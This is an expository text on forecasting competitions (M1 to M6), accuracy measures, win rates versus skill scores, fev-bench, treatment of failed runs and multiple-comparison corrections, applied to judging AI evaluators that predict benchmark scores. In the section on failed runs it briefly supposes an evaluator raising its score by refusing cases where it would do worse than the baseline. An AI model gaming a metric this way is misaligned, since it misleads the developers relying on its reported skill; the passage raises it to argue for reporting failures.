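- The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each absolute error by the actual value.
- The mean squared error.
- The median absolute percentage error.
- The average rank, where the most accurate method on a forecast gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on.
- "Percentage better", the share of comparisons in which one method has a smaller error than another. This is the same idea as a win rate.

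Each 1982 table of percentage better is named for one method and shows how often that method beat each of the others. In the Naive 1 table, a 60 beside a method means that Naive 1 beat it 60% of the time, so low numbers are good for the listed method.

*Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) contains seven outside commentaries and replies from the participants. In one reply, Robert Winkler reports that a simple average of six methods beat each individual method between 53% and 70% of the time over the 1,001 series, with an average of 59%. The combination had the best average rank at every horizon up to 12 periods, but on average it still failed to beat an individual method about 41% of the time.

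The average ranks need to be read more carefully. The next table gives some entries from the 1982 paper, each showing a method's advantage in average rank over single exponential smoothing, which forecasts a weighted average of past values with the most weight on recent ones. A positive number means the method ranked better.

| Method | All series | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
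| Holt (adds a trend) | −0.01 | 1.04 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Holt-Winters (adds trend and seasons) | 0.02 | 1.04 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Automatic AEP (adapts its weights over time) | −0.08 | 1.10 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| Bayesian forecasting | −0.09 | 0.75 | −0.13 | −0.17 |

On yearly series, Holt ranked about one place better than single exponential smoothing. On monthly series it ranked slightly worse, and over all series the two were level. But the overall column doesn't give every series the same weight. A monthly series supplies 18 forecasts and a yearly one only 6, so monthly series make up 62% of the cases and 80% of the forecasts. Weighting Holt's three results by the number of forecasts gives

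(1,086 × 1.04 + 1,624 × 0.27 − 11,106 × 0.15) / 13,816 = −0.01

which is the printed figure, and the same calculation reproduces the other three rows. If each series had counted once, Holt's advantage would have been +0.15, and none of the four methods would have come out clearly behind. The printed overall differences are too small to be statistically significant, but the example shows how a weighting that few readers would notice can change the order.

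### From Naive 1 to Comb

Suppose a shop sold 90 units in the first quarter of last year and 132 in the fourth. Fourth-quarter sales are typically 1.2 times the average quarter and first-quarter sales 0.9 times. The competitions' main baselines would forecast the next quarter as follows:

- Naive 1 repeats the last value, 132. This is the no-change forecast, or persistence.
- Seasonal naive repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, 90.
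- Naive 2 removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back: 132 / 1.2 × 0.9 = 99.
- Comb also works on the seasonally adjusted series, but it averages three forecasts. One comes from single exponential smoothing, one from Holt's method and one from a damped version in which the trend gradually flattens out. If they are 108, 114 and 111, the average is 111 and the final forecast is 111 × 0.9 = 99.9.

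Naive 2 is usually much harder to beat than Naive 1 on seasonal data. In one of the commentaries that Armstrong and Lusk collected, Robert McLaughlin compared 15 methods on 68 monthly series from M1. He measured their skill over Naive 1, though he called it something else. Naive 1 had an average error of 20.0%. The best method had 38% skill over it, and the only method described as failing to beat it was quadratic exponential smoothing, with an error of 20.4%. Only six of the 15 beat Naive 2. McLaughlin concluded that the methods had done well against Naive 1 only because they forecast the seasonal pattern.

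### M3 and M4

M3 had 1,428 monthly, 756 quarterly and 645 yearly series, plus 174 others, according to the International Institute of Forecasters. The organisers replaced MAPE with a "symmetric" version, sMAPE, which divides by the average of the actual and forecast values:

sMAPE = average of 200 × |actual − forecast| / (|actual| + |forecast|)

Hyndman reports that, by this measure, the best entries were two commercial programs and Theta, a simple method that combines a straight trend line with exponential smoothing. Makridakis and Hibon (2000) relied on descriptive statistics in *The M3-Competition* and did not include significance tests. A later paper, *The M3 Competition* (2005), supplied them.

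M4 had 100,000 series, of which 95% were yearly, quarterly or monthly. The organisers compared 49 submissions with 12 methods that they ran themselves. They ranked the point forecasts by a single number, the overall weighted average (OWA), although they also published its two components. One component is sMAPE and the other is MASE, which in M4 divides a method's absolute error by the average error of seasonal naive forecasts in the training data. The organisers average each measure over all the series, divide by Naive 2's result and take the mean of the two ratios:

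OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive 2 + MASE / MASE of Naive 2)

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 2 | 13.564 | 1.912 | 1.000 |
| Comb | 12.555 | 1.663 | 0.898 |
| Theta | 12.309 | 1.696 | 0.897 |
| Winner | 11.374 | 1.536 | 0.821 |

For the winner, the two ratios are 11.374 / 13.564 = 0.839 and 1.536 / 1.912 = 0.803, and their average, the OWA, is 0.821. 1 − OWA is a kind of skill score over Naive 2, here 18%. The organisers average the errors across series before dividing, so a series that Naive 2 forecasts almost perfectly can't produce an enormous ratio.

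The winner, a method by Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*, put its improvement over Comb at 9.4% in sMAPE. The improvement in MASE was 7.6%, so the often-quoted "almost 10%" uses the more favourable measure. Makridakis and Petropoulos count 16 submissions that beat Comb, about a third of the total, though an earlier count by the organisers gave 17. Only the top six beat it by more than 5%.

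*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat Comb, and only one beat Naive 2. But the two best entries both used some machine learning. The runner-up took a weighted average of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, with weights chosen by a learned model. In M4, learning seems to have worked best as an addition to simple forecasting methods.

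Makridakis and Petropoulos describe M4 as the start of a "forecasting spring" after a long winter in which complex methods had failed to beat simple ones. They write that Theta was 2.46% more accurate than Naive 2 in M3, and that M4's winner improved on Naive 2 by 19.3%. These figures are not comparable. The first is the gap in percentage points between Naive 2's sMAPE of 15.47 and Theta's 13.01. The second is the gap between Naive 2's error and the winner's, divided by the winner's error. The ordinary skill formula divides by Naive 2's error instead, which gives 15.9% for Theta in M3 and 16.1% for the winner in M4, so the two improvements were almost the same.

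M4 still shows real progress, because the organisers also ran Theta on the M4 series, where its skill over Naive 2 in sMAPE was 9.3%, compared with the winner's 16.1%. The two competitions used different data, and we can measure how much that affects skill only by running the same method on both.

### M5 and M6

M5 was a contest on the website Kaggle to forecast 28 days of unit sales at ten Walmart stores. Unlike entrants in M4, entrants in M5 also had prices and a calendar of events. The 42,840 series included sales of single products in single stores and totals for departments, stores and states. Series with higher sales in dollars had more weight in the score.

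Of the 5,507 teams, 48.4% beat Naive 1 (repeating the last day's sales), 35.8% beat seasonal naive and 7.5% beat the organisers' strongest baseline. That baseline used exponential smoothing to forecast sales of each product in each store, then added up the forecasts. Many entrants to a public contest are probably beginners or lose interest, so these shares are weak evidence of what a careful team can achieve. The winner's error was about 22% lower than the strongest baseline's.

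Machine learning also went from trailing in M4 to leading in M5. The winning team and most of the other leading teams used LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees. One likely reason is that M5 had data on thousands of related products, including prices and events, which gave a model much more to learn from than M4's mostly short series from unrelated sources. An AI evaluator that learns from many systems' answers to the same benchmarks is therefore closer to M5, while a developer with scores from only a few systems is probably closer to M4.

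In M6, teams forecast financial markets in real time for a year. Every four weeks, they gave the probability that each of 100 stocks and funds would land in each fifth of the ranking by return. The baseline gave every fifth a 20% chance. Its ranked probability score, which averages the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities, is always 0.16 because exactly 20 of the 100 assets land in each fifth. Like the constant 0.5 in the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, this baseline needs no data. Only 38 of the 163 teams (23%) beat it. When outcomes are as hard to predict as stock returns, even a forecast with no information is a demanding baseline.

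### Criticisms and the organisers' replies

Critics have objected to percentage errors since M1. A forecast of 11 for an actual value of 1 has an error of 1,000%, and a few such forecasts can dominate an average. Makridakis and colleagues dealt with this by leaving a series out of a method's average when the method's MAPE on that series exceeded 1,000%. The averages for different methods therefore cover slightly different series, and excluding a method's worst series lowers its average error.

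The symmetric version has its own bias, towards forecasts that are too high. When the actual value is 100, a forecast of 150 has an sMAPE of 40%, while a forecast of 50 has an sMAPE of 67%.

Averaging squared errors over series lets a series in billions of dollars outweigh an unemployment rate. Bayesian forecasting had the lowest mean squared error in M1 but was mediocre on the other measures. Robert Fildes, who had run the Bayesian method, reports in his reply in Armstrong and Lusk that its advantage over exponential smoothing disappeared when he later switched to a geometric mean, which doesn't depend on the units.

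Ranks and the "percentage better" measure avoid these problems because they ignore the size of the errors. Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler reject them for the same reason in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, and add that ranks depend on how many methods take part. Makridakis had argued in 1983 that different users need different measures. A company managing its stock should use squared error because large misses are costly. The "percentage better" measure suits a choice between two methods when the size of the error doesn't matter.

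There are reasonable grounds for printing several measures, but doing so lets entrants quote the one that suits them. David Pack, one of the commentators, counted 16,710 numbers in the 1982 tables and doubted that most readers could learn anything from them. Makridakis explained that the first draft had fewer tables and more text. The participants objected to his interpretations and demanded the tables in which their own methods did better. M4 solved much of this problem by naming OWA as the ranking measure in its rules. Even so, Theta beats Comb on sMAPE and loses to it on MASE, and their OWA scores differ by only 0.001, so which ranks higher depends on giving the two measures exactly equal weight.

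The order can also depend on the moment of forecasting. Pack objected that M1 used a single starting point for each series. In response, Robert Carbone, who had entered Automatic AEP, and the Box-Jenkins analyst Allan Andersen moved the starting point through the withheld data. They made 1,528 forecasts of the next value for the same 111 series:

| Measure | Forecasts | Box-Jenkins | Automatic AEP |
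|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 111, single start | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| MAPE | 1,528, many starts | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Median percentage error | 111, single start | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Median percentage error | 1,528, many starts | 5.2 | 5.4 |

The differences are minor, as Carbone thought, but the two methods switch order on both measures, so M1's single-start results weren't enough to determine which was better at forecasting the next value.

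Nobody can draw a random sample of all time series, and critics have asked what the competitions' series represent. Paul Newbold argued in 1983 that formal statistical inference was therefore impossible. Fildes replied that agricultural experiments rarely use randomly chosen fields either. The mix of series still affects the results. In M1, Rudolf Lewandowski's method had an average error of 13.7% on 33 series about firms and 18.2% on 35 about whole economies, while Emanuel Parzen's method averaged 18.4% and 11.2%. How the two methods compare overall therefore depends partly on how many series of each kind the collection contains.

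Fildes, a "competition sceptic" by the time of M4, compares M4's daily business series with 2,000 daily retail series in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*. Exponential smoothing had an error of 1.7% on the M4 series and 11.1% on the retail series, and it improved on seasonal naive by 15% and 27% respectively. He concludes that each organisation should run its own competition on its own data and use M4 only to decide which methods to include. The same advice seems sound for a developer choosing an AI evaluator, since an evaluator's skill varies just as much with the choice of benchmarks and systems.

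### Practices for AI evaluation

Several of the competitions' practices would be easy to adopt. The organisers run the baselines themselves, on the same cases as the entries. Running Laplace's rule on the hidden cases of the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, for example, would take its organisers almost no effort. M4's organisers also reproduced the forecasts of nearly half of the submissions, including the top nine, and published the code, so later researchers can use a strong entry as their own baseline.

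Every case should also count, including those on which a method fails. An AI evaluator may crash, refuse to answer or return something that isn't a number. Dropping these cases repeats M1's mistake with the 1,000% errors. A rule fixed in advance, such as substituting the baseline's prediction for the missing one, keeps the cases identical for every method. The researchers should also say whether they weight cases equally or by the number of questions, since M1's monthly series show how much the weighting can matter.

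Entrants should commit to their forecasts before they can see the outcomes. M4's entries closed on 31 May 2018 and the test data came out on 4 July, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. But the outcomes already existed, so this safeguard relied on entrants not finding them elsewhere. M6 gave stronger protection because entrants forecast returns that had not yet occurred. This difference matters for language models, which may have read published benchmark scores during training. Park and colleagues' test on newly published records comes closer to M6's design, and an evaluator's builders could go further by registering predictions for unreleased models.

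## Average skill and win rate over many tasks

M4's organisers averaged each method's errors over all the series and then divided by Naive 2's average. They could instead have divided each error by Naive 2's error on the same series and then averaged the ratios. The order can change whether an evaluator looks better or worse than its baseline.

### Three averages of relative error

Take again an evaluator that halves the baseline's loss on one task and doubles it on another:

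| | Baseline's loss | Evaluator's loss | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Task 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

There are three common ways to combine the two results:

- The ratio of total losses is (5 + 4)/(10 + 2) = 0.75, a skill of 25%.
- The arithmetic mean of the ratios is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, a skill of −25%.
- The geometric mean of the ratios is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, a skill of zero. With R tasks, it is the R-th root of the product of the ratios.

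The ratio of total losses is a weighted arithmetic mean of the per-task ratios, with each task weighted by its share of the baseline's total loss (10/12 and 2/12 here). If the baseline's losses had been 2 and 10, the same per-task ratios would have given 21/12 = 1.75, a skill of −75%. The other two averages would not have changed. Adding losses also requires comparable units. Errors in percentage points can be added across benchmarks, but adding them to Brier scores would be meaningless.

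The best-known argument for the geometric mean comes from computer engineering, where people divide a machine's running times by those of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that taking the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions. One of their examples has three processors and two programs, which make up 60% and 40% of the workload. The rows of mean ratios below are calculated from their running times:

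| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Mean ratio to X | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Mean ratio to Y | 1.40 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Mean ratio to Z | 1.10 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean of times | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| Arithmetic mean of times | 28 | 38 | 32 |

The arithmetic mean of the ratios makes whichever processor is the reference look fastest. The two-task example has the same problem. The evaluator averages 1.25 relative to the baseline, and the baseline averages 1.25 relative to the evaluator, so each appears 25% worse than the other. With the geometric mean, the reference cancels out, and the order of the processors is always Y, X, Z.

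Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Processor Y has the best geometric mean but takes the longest to run the actual workload. Smith's rule was to add up the times before normalising, which gives the ratio of totals.

Smith is right when the total is meaningful. Seconds add up to the time a machine is busy. Points of error may add up in a similar way for a developer who loses about as much from a 4-point miss on one benchmark as on another, and in that case the ratio of totals is the natural choice. If the tasks use different losses, the total isn't meaningful, and the geometric mean is better than the arithmetic mean. It is also never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same error ratios, so builders who switch from averaging skill scores to the geometric mean can only raise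 their evaluator's reported skill.

The geometric mean works badly when a loss is close to zero. Suppose an evaluator equals its baseline on nine tasks and has a relative error of 0.001 on the tenth. The geometric mean of the relative errors is 0.50, which gives a skill of 50%, whereas the arithmetic mean gives 10%. If the evaluator's loss on the tenth task were exactly zero, the geometric mean would give a skill of 100% regardless of its results on the others. If the baseline were nearly perfect on the tenth task instead, and the relative error were 1,000, the geometric mean would give a skill of −100% and the arithmetic mean about −10,000%. The geometric mean is therefore less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to huge relative errors, but more sensitive to tiny ones. Single cases often have losses near zero, so it is safer to average the losses over a task's cases before dividing by the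 baseline's average loss.

### Pairwise and average win rate

The pairwise win rate is the share of tasks on which one method beats another, with a tie counted as half a win. It applies the M competitions' "percentage better" measure to tasks. A method's average win rate is the mean of its pairwise win rates against all the other methods in the comparison.

Average win rate puts methods in the same order as average rank. A method that comes third among 21 on some task has lost to two of the other 20, so it wins 90% of its comparisons there. Averaging over tasks gives

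average win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1)/(M − 1)

where M is the number of methods. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, prove this and also show that Elo-style ratings produce the same order if every method runs on every task. Without ties, the order is also that of the Borda count, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, point out. That is a voting rule from 1781 in which a candidate gets a point for each rival ranked lower on each ballot.

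Because all of these measures ignore the size of the differences, a few very large wins are not enough to rank a model first. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks when models were ranked by average win rate and 13 when they were ranked by plain average score.

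A more awkward property is that average win rate depends on who else takes part. An example in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) has two models with scores on three tasks, where higher is better. The first model has the same score throughout, and the second is better on two tasks and worse on the third. The last three columns give the average win rates as models with scores of 9, 9 and 9 join:

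| Model | Scores | Two models | One added | Two added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 10, 10 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Second | 12, 12, 8 | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The added models are worse than the first model on every task, and no model's score changes, but adding them turns a clear win for the second model into a tie and then into a loss. Developers of a learned evaluator could cause this reversal by accident if they included five variants of the same weak predictor in the comparison.

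Pairwise win rates don't have this problem, because other methods can't affect them. The number to report for whether an evaluator beats a trivial predictor is therefore its pairwise win rate against that predictor. But pairwise win rates can't always be turned into a ranking. Suppose that on three tasks, method A has losses of 1, 2 and 3, method B has losses of 2, 3 and 1, and method C has losses of 3, 1 and 2. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

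### How fev-bench reports both

Shchur and colleagues use both measures in fev-bench, a set of 100 tasks in forecasting time series. The tasks come from seven domains, such as energy, retail and health, and 21 methods take part. The loss is the scaled quantile loss, which extends MASE from single forecasts to nine quantiles between 10% and 90%, so it also measures how well a method judges its own uncertainty. The baseline is the seasonal naive forecast. The skill of a method is

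skill = 1 − exp(average over tasks of log(clipped relative error))

The exponential of an average logarithm is the geometric mean. Clipping counts any relative error below 0.01 as 0.01 and any above 100 as 100. With 100 tasks, a single task at either limit changes the overall relative error by less than 5%. However, once a relative error reaches a limit, the order of the methods can depend on the baseline.

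To measure uncertainty, Shchur and colleagues use a bootstrap over tasks:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute the pairwise win rate and the pairwise skill of two methods on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Each draw uses the same tasks for both methods, so a draw of difficult tasks affects both. The intervals are wide even with 100 tasks. A method that wins 60 of them has an interval of roughly 50% to 70%. Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, was clearly ahead of every other method, but two other pretrained models, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, were too close to each other to rank. The procedure treats each task as independent, although some tasks use the same data at different frequencies. Resampling whole clusters of related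 tasks would give more conservative intervals.

### When win rate and skill disagree

The table shows some of the results. The average ranks are calculated from the win rates.

| Method | Average win rate | Average rank | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 2.7 | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 4.3 | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 5.1 | 42.2% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 11.9 | 20.7% |
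| CatBoost | 34.4% | 14.1 | 23.0% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | 14.4 | −26.8% |
| LightGBM | 31.8% | 14.6 | 21.0% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 17.1 | 0% |

Average skill and win rate give the same ranking at the top. Further down, the statistical ensemble, which combines several classical forecasting models, has a higher win rate but lower average skill than CatBoost, a program that builds decision trees.

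A method can have a higher win rate but lower average skill if it is slightly better on many tasks and much worse on a few. Suppose one method has a relative error of 0.70 on eight tasks and 1.30 on two, while another has 0.77 on all ten. The first wins 80% of the tasks, but its geometric mean error is 0.79, so its skill is 21%, against 23% for the second. Those are nearly the skills of the ensemble and CatBoost, though the real pattern over 100 tasks is surely messier. The average win rates also don't show how often the ensemble beat CatBoost, since they cover all 20 opponents. Where many methods have similar errors, a tiny improvement can move a method past several others at once and raise its average win rate a lot.

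AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, is a more extreme case. It wins slightly more often than LightGBM, but its skill is 48 points lower. Very large errors on a few tasks are enough to cause this. For example, if a model's errors were 20% below the baseline's on 90 tasks and about 80 times the baseline's on the other ten, its skill would be about −27%. AutoETS has a skill of 2% for point forecasts, so these are usable on the whole, and the very large errors are presumably in the ranges it puts around them.

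Win rate measures how often a method is better, and skill measures by how much, averaged over the tasks. AutoETS and LightGBM would seem interchangeable from their win rates alone. AutoETS may well be better than repeating last season's values on most tasks, though a reader who saw only the skill scores would think it was usually worse. It might be quite a good method with a check for the occasional absurd forecast.

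### Failed runs

The ensemble did not finish four of the 100 tasks within the six-hour limit. Shchur and colleagues assign a failed run the seasonal naive forecast's error, which gives it a relative error of 1. Those four failures probably don't explain why the ensemble has less skill than CatBoost. To match CatBoost, it would have needed a relative error of about 0.48 on the four tasks, or a skill of 52%. Even Chronos-2 averages 47%.

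The software behind fev-bench offers three treatments, which AutoGluon's *Analysis methods*, its documentation, describes. It can stop with an error message, which is the default, drop every task on which any method failed, or fill in the baseline's result. (The same documentation says in one place that the software ranks methods by skill, but the code sorts them by win rate. For the ensemble and CatBoost, that changes the order.)

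Dropping a task for every method keeps them compared on the same tasks, but one unreliable method can then remove tasks from all the others. If long or complicated tasks cause most of the failures, the remaining tasks are also easier. Dropping a task only for the method that failed is worse. In another example from *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, a model has win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three tasks, and a rival has 0.8 on each. Omitting the third task from the first model's results raises its average from 0.6 to 0.9, above the rival's 0.8.

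Filling in the baseline's result is the best of these for AI evaluators, because a developer whose evaluator fails can still use the median. However, the rule rewards failure when a model's overall skill is negative. AutoETS has negative skill, so each of its three failures scored better than its average run. An evaluator could also raise its score by refusing cases where it would probably do worse than the baseline. This would be useful if users do fall back on the baseline, but it would hide how rarely the evaluator works. Reports should therefore show the number of failures beside the skill score, as fev-bench does.

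Shchur and colleagues use a similar substitution when a pretrained model was trained on a task's data. They replace its result with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older model that wasn't trained on any of the tasks' data. This applies to 28% of the tasks for Moirai-2.0, so its skill of 39.3% partly reflects the results of Chronos-Bolt, whose own skill is 38.9%. To check the effect, they left out Moirai-2.0 and the 10 tasks whose data any other model had been trained on, and the order of the remaining methods stayed the same. The same substitution could work for a language model whose training data included some of the benchmark scores it is supposed to predict.

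### The worst tasks and the choice of weights

Average skill and win rate, even taken together, can hide a group of tasks on which a method fails. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses fev-bench's skill score and win rate on 37,665 tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. For example, a method has to forecast how a server's power use responds when someone changes its clock speed. In "Replay" tasks the new setting already appears in the history, while in "Novel" tasks it lies outside the range seen so far. The baseline repeats the last value.

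Linear regression has a skill of 26.2% over all the tasks, 49.0% on Replay tasks and −6.7% on Novel tasks. The overall skill comes from the geometric mean of the two groups' error ratios, where each ratio is one minus the skill: √(0.510 × 1.067) = 0.738. It therefore depends on the designers' decision to generate equal numbers of both kinds of task. If 80% of the tasks had been Replay, the overall skill would have been about 41%, and if 80% had been Novel, about 8%. A user who only needs forecasts for new settings would be better off repeating the last value. On Novel tasks that changed five settings at once, the regression's skill fell to −49.8%.

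A report should therefore list the worst tasks, with the raw losses of both the evaluator and its baseline, since a very poor ratio may only mean that the baseline was almost perfect. The number of tasks with a relative error above 1 is also useful, and readers can calculate it from the pairwise win rate against the baseline if there are no ties.

The remaining choice is how much each task should count, and statistics can't settle it. In fev-bench, energy has 26 tasks and nature has 5, so energy has about five times the influence. Shchur and colleagues recalculated the results with equal total weight for each domain, and again with equal total weight for each of six groups of frequencies, from minutes to years:

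| Equal weight for each | Ensemble's win rate | CatBoost's win rate | Ensemble's skill | CatBoost's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 45.5% | 34.4% | 20.7% | 23.0% |
| Domain | 47.6% | 33.0% | 21.5% | 20.6% |
| Frequency group | 52.7% | 31.8% | 23.2% | 20.5% |

The paper describes the ranking as nearly identical under all three schemes, which is fair for most methods. But the ensemble overtakes CatBoost on skill under both alternatives, so win rate and skill now put the two in the same order. Weighting frequencies equally roughly doubles the influence of monthly, quarterly and yearly tasks, and the ensemble presumably does better on those.

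The choice of loss also matters. For point forecasts with equally weighted tasks, CatBoost is ahead on both measures, with a win rate of 52.4% against 47.7% and a skill of 23.7% against 16.4%. These results don't establish which of the two is the better forecaster in general.

Smith advised people comparing computers to weight each program by its share of the work the machine will do. Similarly, a developer who mostly tests coding agents can give coding benchmarks most of the weight when judging an evaluator, but only if the researchers publish the losses for every task, as Shchur and colleagues do. Researchers who don't know how people will use their evaluator should pick a simple weighting, such as equal weight for each benchmark, before they see the results. They should also show whether a reasonable alternative changes the order.

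## Testing many evaluators on many tasks at once

An evaluator can have a positive skill score and win most of its tasks by luck. A significance test calculates the probability that a predictor with no real advantage would do at least as well. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 5%. This threshold works for one comparison planned in advance. With dozens of tasks or evaluators, some comparisons will meet it by luck, so researchers need other procedures.

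### One evaluator against one baseline

The usual tests start from the paired difference on each task, which is the baseline's loss minus the evaluator's. Suppose an evaluator beats its baseline on nine benchmarks, by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 4.5 points, and loses by 12 points on a tenth. On average it is 1.05 points better. Three common tests give very different p-values, counting equally extreme results in either direction:

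| Test | Information used | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Size of each difference | 1.05 / 1.51 = 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Order of the sizes | Rank sums of 45 and 10 | 0.08 |
| Sign test | Direction only | 9 wins out of 10 | 0.02 |

The t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number. It assumes that the tasks are independent and that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. With ten differences, one of them huge, the second assumption is doubtful.

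The sign test assumes only that the tasks are independent and that an evaluator without skill has an even chance of winning each one. Researchers usually drop ties. With ten tasks, there are 1,024 equally likely sequences of wins and losses, and 11 of them contain nine or ten wins. Doubling 11/1,024 to include nine or ten losses gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02.

Wilcoxon's test ranks the differences by size, from 1 for the smallest to 10 for the largest. The single loss has rank 10. If each rank were equally likely to be a win or a loss, the losing ranks would add up to 10 or less in 43 of the 1,024 possible patterns, and doubling that share gives a two-sided p-value of 0.08. The test assumes that without skill the differences would be symmetric around zero. It also compares sizes across tasks, so the tasks need comparable units. The logarithm of the relative error is a good choice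 because swapping the evaluator and the baseline only changes its sign.

All three p-values are correct. The t-test assesses the average loss and the sign test assesses the win rate, so they give different results for an evaluator that wins often but loses badly when it loses. Researchers should therefore choose the test together with their main measure, before they see the results. Running all three tests and reporting only the p-value of 0.02 is a small case of the multiple-comparisons problem.

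Forecasts made in sequence need a different standard error. If an evaluator predicts scores two weeks ahead every week, neighbouring forecasts cover overlapping periods, and one surprise can spoil both. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for this situation in 1995:

DM = d̄ / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) / T)

Here d̄ is the average paired difference, T is the number of forecasts, h is how many steps ahead each forecast is made, γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. If 100 weekly forecasts have an average difference of 0.2 and a variance of 1, ignoring the overlap gives a statistic of 0.2/0.1 = 2.0, which is just significant. If the forecasts are made two weeks ahead and γ₁ is 0.4, the standard error rises to √(1.8/100) = 0.134 and the statistic falls to 1.5, which is not significant.

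The Diebold–Mariano test assumes that the average difference, its variance and these covariances stay the same over time. That is a strong assumption for AI systems, because an evaluator that predicts one generation of models well may fail on the next.

### Chance findings

If an evaluator has no skill on any of 40 tasks and its builders test each task separately for an improvement at the 5% level, they should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 significant wins. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Two-sided tests would produce about one false win and one false loss.

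Trying many evaluators has the same effect. An evaluator without skill has a 2.1% chance of winning 15 or more of 20 tasks. With ten such evaluators, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or about 19%, if their results are independent. In practice they all face the same baseline, so when it does badly on a task, all ten are more likely to win. If the losses of the ten evaluators and the baseline are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance falls to roughly 15%, which is still much higher than the 2.1% for a single evaluator.

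The right procedure depends on whether the researchers want to know if an evaluator has skill overall, which tasks it has skill on, or which of several evaluators is best. Overall skill is the easiest to test. If the researchers named one evaluator, one baseline and one measure in advance, they can run a single test on the differences between the evaluator and the baseline across all the tasks, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

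A single test across all tasks can also detect skill that is too small to show up on separate tasks. Suppose the true improvement on each of 40 independent tasks is 0.8 standard errors. The average improvement over all 40 would be about 5 standard errors above zero. Tested on each task separately, the evaluator would show a significant improvement on only about eight, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it fails on the other 32. The number of significant results is also informative, since an evaluator without skill would get five or more out of 40 only about 5% of the time.

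### Finding the tasks with skill

To list the tasks on which an evaluator has skill, researchers have to decide which kind of error to limit. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in the list. The false discovery rate is the expected share of the list that is false. Here are ten invented p-values, one per task, with the limits that two standard procedures set at 5%:

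| Position | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.46 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Seven tasks pass without any correction. The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides 5% by the number of tests and applies the result, 0.005, to all of them. Only two tasks pass. Sture Holm improved on it in 1979:

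1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and report the ones before it.

This gives three findings, since 0.012 is above 0.0071. Holm's procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests depend on one another. If there is no real skill on m₀ of the m tasks, the procedure can have passed at most m − m₀ tasks when it reaches the first of those m₀, so the limit there is at most 0.05/m₀. A false finding therefore requires at least one of the m₀ p-values to fall below 0.05/m₀, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

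Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure for the false discovery rate in 1995:

1. Sort the p-values as before.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and report it and every smaller one.

The last one here is 0.028, in sixth place, so there are six findings, including 0.026, even though it is above its own limit. The reasoning is that if there were no skill on any of the ten tasks, this cutoff would produce 10 × 0.028 = 0.28 findings on average, which is about 5% of six.

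Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, and it also holds for some kinds of positive dependence. A version that works under any dependence divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For ten tests, this sum is 2.93, and the stricter limits leave one finding here, fewer than Holm's procedure leaves.

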